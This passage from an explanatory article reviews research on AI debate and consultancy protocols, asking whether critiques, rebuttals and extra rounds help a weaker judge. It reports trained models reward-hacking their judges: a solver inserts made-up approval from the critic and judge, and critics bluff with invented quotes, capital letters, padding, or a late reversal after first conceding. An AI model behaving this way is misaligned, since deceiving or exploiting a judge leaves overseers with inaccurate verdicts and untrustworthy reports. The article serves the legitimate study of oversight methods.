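The researchers then removed the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening position. This made no measurable difference. For the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. For the other two pairs, debate didn't help, whether or not it included rebuttals.

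The verdicts agreed on 94% of the 120 puzzles, so about seven changed. The experiment could therefore have missed a small benefit from rebuttals, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the benefit from the critic's first message.

### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the pairs that benefited from those that didn't:

1. The critic was better at recognizing wrong solutions than the judge was when it saw only the problem and the solution.
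2. The judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

The difference in raw ability between debater and judge doesn't explain the results. The gap in problems solved alone was almost the same for the first Qwen pair (8.5 points) and the gpt-oss pair (8.7 points), but only the Qwen pair benefited. The gpt-oss pair differed in that its critic had no advantage in spotting errors, and its judge did much less checking of its own after receiving a critique.

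Both conditions held for the same three pairs and failed for the same two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

The first condition helps explain why rebuttals added nothing. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score was already within three points of the critic's own after one message from the critic. Further speeches could hardly give the judge information that the critic didn't have.

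The tasks probably contributed too. As with the vacation question, two messages are enough in theory to settle whether a program works on every input. If the critic has found a real counterexample, the proposer has no good reply. Another reply can be useful in a dispute over what a character in a story meant, because a debater can answer a misleading quote with the sentence that follows it.

More text from the same side didn't help the judge as much as a critic did. On the programming problems, the researchers replaced the single consultant with two independent ones, but this didn't close the gap with debate for the first Qwen pair.

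Macro-F1 may overstate the gains from debate because it also depends on how often judges accept solutions. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge who guesses at random scores 50 when accepting half of them but only about 40 when accepting 90%. Consultancy makes judges more likely to accept, so debate could score higher just by making them accept less often. But that would also make them reject more correct solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of correct solutions that they rejected stayed about the same, so these judges did get better at telling right from wrong.

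Readers of the preprint raised the more serious objection that this isn't an adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree with the proposer and both can win or lose together. Elasky and colleagues themselves describe the critic as closer to a verifier than an advocate. They chose this design partly to avoid making consultancy look bad by forcing the consultant to lie.

This limits what we can conclude from the lack of an effect from rebuttals. The critic's mistakes usually involved accepting a wrong solution. It rarely invented a fault in a correct one, so an honest proposer seldom had a false accusation to answer. If the critic had to attack every solution, even correct ones, the judge might need the proposer's reply to recognize a bad objection. The experiment supports asking for one sincere second opinion, but it doesn't show that a single message from each side is enough when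 one of them is trying to deceive the judge.

The result also covers only the judge's verdicts, not what models learn from them. Experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggest that when models train against a judge, an extra rebuttal may help more if the judge is weak.

### Do the judge's own questions help?

Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they read a finished debate or could question the debaters during it. They tested 21 judges on 47 questions. In one version, the judge read a debate of six messages. In the other, she could comment or ask the debaters a question after each exchange, which gave her two chances to steer the debate toward whatever she was unsure about. Model judges were less accurate when a model asked questions during the debate.

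The result with human judges surprised the researchers. One possible explanation is that an opponent who has read the story already asks better questions than a judge who hasn't. Debaters ignoring the judge doesn't seem to be the main reason, since an honest debater failed to address the judge's concerns in only 5% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. The study split its 953 human judgments among debates and consultancies with and without human questions, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

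Elasky and colleagues also let the judge ask questions in preliminary experiments with one of their Qwen models. They found no significant effect on accuracy and left the questions out of the main study.

Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between sessions where the human judge asked the questions and sessions where GPT-4-Turbo asked them, even though questions ought to matter more in a consultancy, where nobody else will challenge the expert. In 74% of their consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. If the judge asks for contrary evidence and gets none, she can't tell whether it doesn't exist or the consultant is hiding it. Michael and colleagues saw the same problem in 52% of the wrong verdicts in their human consultancies, even though those judges could keep asking questions if they accepted a penalty.

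Two newer studies with human judges show that questions can give little protection. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were skeptical of those views. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o sent three messages each, and the judge could question either copy after each exchange. In the consultancies, a single copy opened its case, answered the judge's questions and then presented its final evidence.

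Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges did worse in the 140 consultancies where they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. They could ask questions, but they kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected judgments from 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each sent three messages of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. In the consultancy condition, which had the same number of exchanges, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

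The debate group's accuracy started below chance, so some of its improvement may be regression to the mean. Accuracy in a separate group, which read the debates before discussing them, rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, but that gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Both studies used three messages per debater throughout, and neither compared debates with and without questions from the judge. They therefore provide evidence for having an opponent, but not for how many rounds a debate should have.

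Carro and colleagues also found that debate can make a weak judge worse. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% correct to 47.5% after reading the same kind of debate, while GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. A format that helps people may therefore not help the models that might replace them as judges.

Some researchers also use "debate" to mean that several models discuss a question and then vote. More discussion might improve the group's answer, but this wouldn't show that a less capable judge can tell which of two experts is right. The participants also decide the answer, so a mistaken majority can persuade a member who had the right answer to change it.

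Carro and colleagues saw this happen when they let judges talk to one another after a debate. Human judges' accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after. Among model judges, some of which the researchers had given false beliefs beforehand, the effect depended on the makeup of the group. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, but rose from 58.3% to 64.3% when seven judges drawn from several models talked without having to agree.

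## Do more rounds help when models are optimized to win over the judge?

The experiments so far measured how often a judge reaches the right verdict. But Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models. If a company rewards a model whenever the judge accepts its answer, the model gradually learns which wrong answers the judge accepts, which researchers call *reward hacking*. An extra message that doesn't improve verdicts in these experiments could still be worth adding during training if it makes the judge's mistakes harder to exploit.

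Suppose 60% of the payroll model's rewrites are correct, and the engineer scores these 90 out of 100. She gives most wrong ones a 20. But one rewrite in a hundred hides its error behind such a reassuring summary that she gives it 100. This blind spot hardly matters if she judges rewrites at random. It matters a lot if the company generates many rewrites and keeps the one she scores highest:

| Rewrites generated | Chance that the highest-scoring one is correct |
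|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

Light selection removes the obvious errors, but heavier selection favors errors that the engineer misses. If a critic pointed out the hidden error every time, accuracy would keep rising toward 100% as selection increased. However, the company would also be selecting or training the critic to win over the engineer, so the critic might find other blind spots in the engineer's judgment.

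### Training against a weaker judge

For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and provided the reward, but was not itself trained. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

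The researchers compared three protocols:

1. Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
2. Bob criticizes the solution before the judge decides.
3. Alice also replies to Bob's critique before the judge decides.

Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, and both reason privately before writing. The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each exchange. If six favor Alice, Alice scores 0.75 and Bob scores 0.25.

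The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% when the judge was given only the solution and at 74.7% when it was also given a critique. When the researchers rewarded the model for matching the known answers instead, accuracy reached 77.3%, so the critique closed about 45% of the gap. The gain from the critique was only two percentage points, and these results come from three training runs without a critique, four with one and a single run with the known answers. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that the critique raised the peak, but describes this figure as overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

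The larger difference came after Alice's accuracy peaked. Without Bob, her accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising, but with Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer. This matters because most tasks that need oversight have no answer key to show when to stop training.

Without Bob, Alice learned to include made-up approval from Bob and the judge in her solutions. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the solver has to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice's solution included invented remarks in which Bob found no flaw and the judge called the reasoning clear. The judge accepted her answer, which was wrong because she had assumed that the last letter would arrive before any more typing. About 90% of her solutions contained such impersonations when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written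 evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

This kind of trick may carry over easily to new problems. The researchers found that when a model was trained on fewer problems, its mathematical ability on new problems fell more than its ability to convince the judge. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific to each one.

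Some of the stability in debate may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions, so she had less opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps. But slower training alone wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak, or why Alice's late solutions didn't show the same tricks.

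### When a rebuttal helps

In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding Alice's rebuttal didn't help. The judge already did well with the critique alone, so there was little for the rebuttal to improve.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The length of the exchange now mattered, as the judge's verdicts deteriorated most without a critique, less with one, and least when Alice could also reply. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With all three messages, it almost matched the level reached with the standard judge and two messages, so one more message partly made up for a less capable judge.

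The rebuttal was useful because Bob had learned to bluff. Against the weakened judge, he often made up quotes from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the question, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed. In one three-message exchange, Bob vaguely told the judge to look closely at a derivative that Alice had calculated correctly. Alice replied by defending the calculation, and the judge accepted her answer.

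Alice also learned to use capital letters and accusations when she answered Bob. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after her reply than after the critique alone. The paper calls this a tentative sign that an extra turn helps, but acknowledges that the researchers had hoped for better behavior from both sides.

Bob's instructions hardly affected his eventual behavior. One version told him to confirm correct solutions and mention only errors that changed the answer, but he got more reward by attacking, and by late in training he rarely conceded. He ended up behaving the same way when told to make the strongest case against Alice.

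Message length mattered as well as the number of messages. When Bob could write as much as he liked, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored verbose arguments. The researchers then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words. This prevented Bob from taking over, although at 150 words he became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The paper concludes that without such limits, debate training probably leads models to exploit the judge by default.

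A word limit also restricts honest critics. In one exchange with a 100-word limit, Bob correctly explained that Alice's minimum was unattainable because an equation she relied on had only one real root at that point. A subtler error might take more than 100 words to explain. Splitting the explanation over several short messages could help, but the experiment didn't test this.

Bob had more trouble bringing the judge to the correct verdict than recognizing errors. In a separate test, the researchers kept Alice fixed and rewarded Bob for correctly classifying her solutions, which he learned to do reasonably well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge either was too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely.

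The rules may have made the judge harder to convince. It had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. So even after accepting that Bob has found a flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem itself. The theoretical debates avoid this because one exposed error is enough to lose.

### Selecting from a tree of possible debates

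Training runs are expensive and depend on many technical settings. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, used selection as a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

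The group worked backward from the end of the exchange:

1. For each critique, favor the rebuttals that raise the judge's score the most.
2. For each solution, favor the critiques that lower the score the most once the rebuttals have been taken into account.
3. Favor the solutions whose scores hold up best.

Each step imitates drawing *n* messages at random and keeping the most successful one, a method called *best-of-N*. A larger *n* means stronger optimization, and the group could vary *n* separately for each player. They measured how often the selected solution was correct, rather than how often the judge was right.

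The main analysis used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles), and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof). The group chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly sometimes, but no more than 60% of the time.

On LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy while raising the judge's confidence in them, as with the larger selections in the payroll table. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On ARC-AGI-1, selecting by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and a rebuttal raised it further. On the Lean proofs, a critique reduced exploitation of the judge, but a rebuttal made the selected proofs less accurate and the judge more likely to accept them.

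Longer exchanges also contain more text, so the group tested whether extra thinking by the solver would work as well. They let Sonnet think for as many tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still produced more accurate answers on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

The Lean result may reflect limits on what the two sides can usefully argue about. Whether Lean accepts a proof can depend on a lemma's exact name or on what a command does in a particular situation. If neither side can run the proof, a rebuttal may add only a confident assertion. Arcadia's results don't establish this explanation, but they show that the last reply can persuade the judge without improving the answers.

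### Does the critic have to be optimized too?

Choosing the strongest critiques made no clear difference to Arcadia's results. Sonnet's unselected critiques worked about as well, and so did unselected rebuttals. Arcadia doesn't rule out a small benefit, because stronger selection leaves fewer critiques to average over, which makes the estimates noisier.

In the "unselected" condition, each solution's score is an average over all 50 of its critiques. A follow-up comment on the results attributes much of the benefit to this averaging and little to picking the most damaging critique, so an overseer who reads only one unselected critique per solution might gain less.

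One programming problem shows what selection can and can't do. In the simplest case that exposes the error in a faulty solution, a walker starts in the middle of a line of three points and moves at random until it has visited them all. This takes five steps on average, one to reach the first end and four more to reach the other. The faulty solution gave six. One critique also calculated six, but called the match a coincidence and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. Another calculated four, called the solution wrong, and reduced the judge's confidence to zero.

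Arcadia presents the second critique as a successful counterexample. The critique points to a case where the solution fails, but its own arithmetic is also wrong. If the solution had given the correct answer, five, the same miscalculation would have been an argument against it. Selecting the critique that most persuades the judge can't distinguish these situations, but a rebuttal might.

The DeepMind experiments suggest that the critic does need training. In preliminary runs, debates with a fixed critic did no better than using no critic. The two results may be compatible, because training gives a solver many more chances to adapt than best-of-N selection does. A fixed critic could be good enough against solutions that happen to get past the judge, but fail once the solver learns what the critic misses. Arcadia's method also selects answers separately for each question, so it can't reveal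 a trick that a model learns on one question and uses on all the others, such as Alice's impersonations.

Testing longer debates with Arcadia's method would soon become unaffordable. Three messages already took about 52,500 calls to the debaters per question, at a cost of roughly $500. Adding a fourth message with 20 versions of each reply would take more than a million calls, or about $10,000 per question at the same price per call. The number of calls grows exponentially because the method explores every branch. A single debate with four messages takes only four calls, and the DeepMind researchers avoided the exponential growth by branching at just one randomly chosen message each time.

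### Who gets the last word

Alice speaks last in the three-message protocol. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its findings with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics but found that the critic learned to exploit the judge. Wells and colleagues compared exchanges of two and four messages, and the critic spoke last in both. With a weak judge, the solutions became more accurate than without a critic, but the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones.

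The longer exchange allowed a new strategy in which the critic approved the solution in its first critique, so the solver had nothing to answer, and then denounced it in its final message. The judge's verdicts deteriorated sharply after the first 50 training steps. These results come from a single set of runs on problems that the debaters could mostly solve from the start, so they are better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it does.

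The solver could improve while the judge got worse because training can favor correct solutions even when the judge rejects most of them. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 1% of incorrect ones. A correct solution then earns ten times as much reward on average as an incorrect one. But the payroll engineer couldn't use this judge to decide whether to install a rewrite, because it would reject 90% of the good ones. Whether an extra message is worthwhile can therefore depend on whether the overseer wants a better model or a reliable verdict.

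A 2026 version of the image game from *AI safety via debate* varied the number of turns while keeping the amount of evidence the same. The judge saw only four of an image's 36 squares. In one version, a single player named the object and chose all four squares. In the debates, an opponent chose two of them, either in one turn after the first player's two or by alternating one square at a time. The table gives the share of images for which the first player named the right object:

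| Judge | Images | No opponent | Two turns | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Handwritten digits | 90.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Fixed | Clothing | 50.6% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| Trained on the game | Handwritten digits | 94.4% | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Trained on the game | Clothing | 75.5% | 75.4% | 65.5% |

The clothing images were altered so that a simple classifier could not tell the categories apart. The fixed judge had learned from randomly chosen squares, so a player that chose squares strategically could mislead it. Adding an opponent prevented much of this, but splitting the same four squares over more turns made almost no difference. Once the judge had learned from the game itself, the opponent no longer helped, and four turns were worse than two.

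That last drop may have little to do with debate. With the trained judge, the players considered only some of the possible moves each turn, 36 pairs of squares in the shorter game but only six single squares in the longer one. With the fixed judge, they played perfectly and the drop disappeared. The game also had no arguments, so players couldn't use a further turn to explain or correct anything.

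### Why the results differ

A critique usually gives most of the protection. A further message seems to help when the critic can still mislead the judge and the solver can show why the critic is wrong. Both conditions held for the weakened judge in the DeepMind experiment, where Bob bluffed about mathematics that Alice could defend. The risk of the critic misleading the judge was much lower with the standard judge, and lower still in Elasky and colleagues' tests without training, where critics rarely invented faults and rebuttals didn't change the results.

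Whether more rounds help doesn't depend only on how much the judge can reason. Arcadia's conclusions about critiques and rebuttals barely changed when it repeated the LiveCodeBench analysis with a judge that could think before deciding, though that judge was still weaker than the model that wrote the arguments. A better predictor may be how many of the critic's false claims the judge accepts. An overseer could measure this on problems with known answers before deciding whether to add rebuttals.

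The experiments also measure success differently. The DeepMind team followed accuracy over a long training run, Arcadia measured it after a modest amount of selection, and the image game used players that could search directly for the judge's weaknesses. A rebuttal might start to help only later in training, once the critic has learned to bluff, or it might help at first and then become another way for the solver to mislead the judge.

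None of these experiments used human judges, and none went beyond four messages. People may not favor long critiques as the model judges did, but they have other weaknesses, and training against human judges would take far more verdicts than people could give. The researchers could notice the exploitation only because every task had answers they could check.

In these experiments, the judge had to decide whether the whole solution was correct, even after the rebuttal answered the critique. Recursive debate instead uses extra messages to narrow the dispute to a smaller claim. The experiments therefore don't test whether deeper debates help when each level makes the judge's task easier. In future work, Arcadia wants to study protocols that split a problem into simpler claims.
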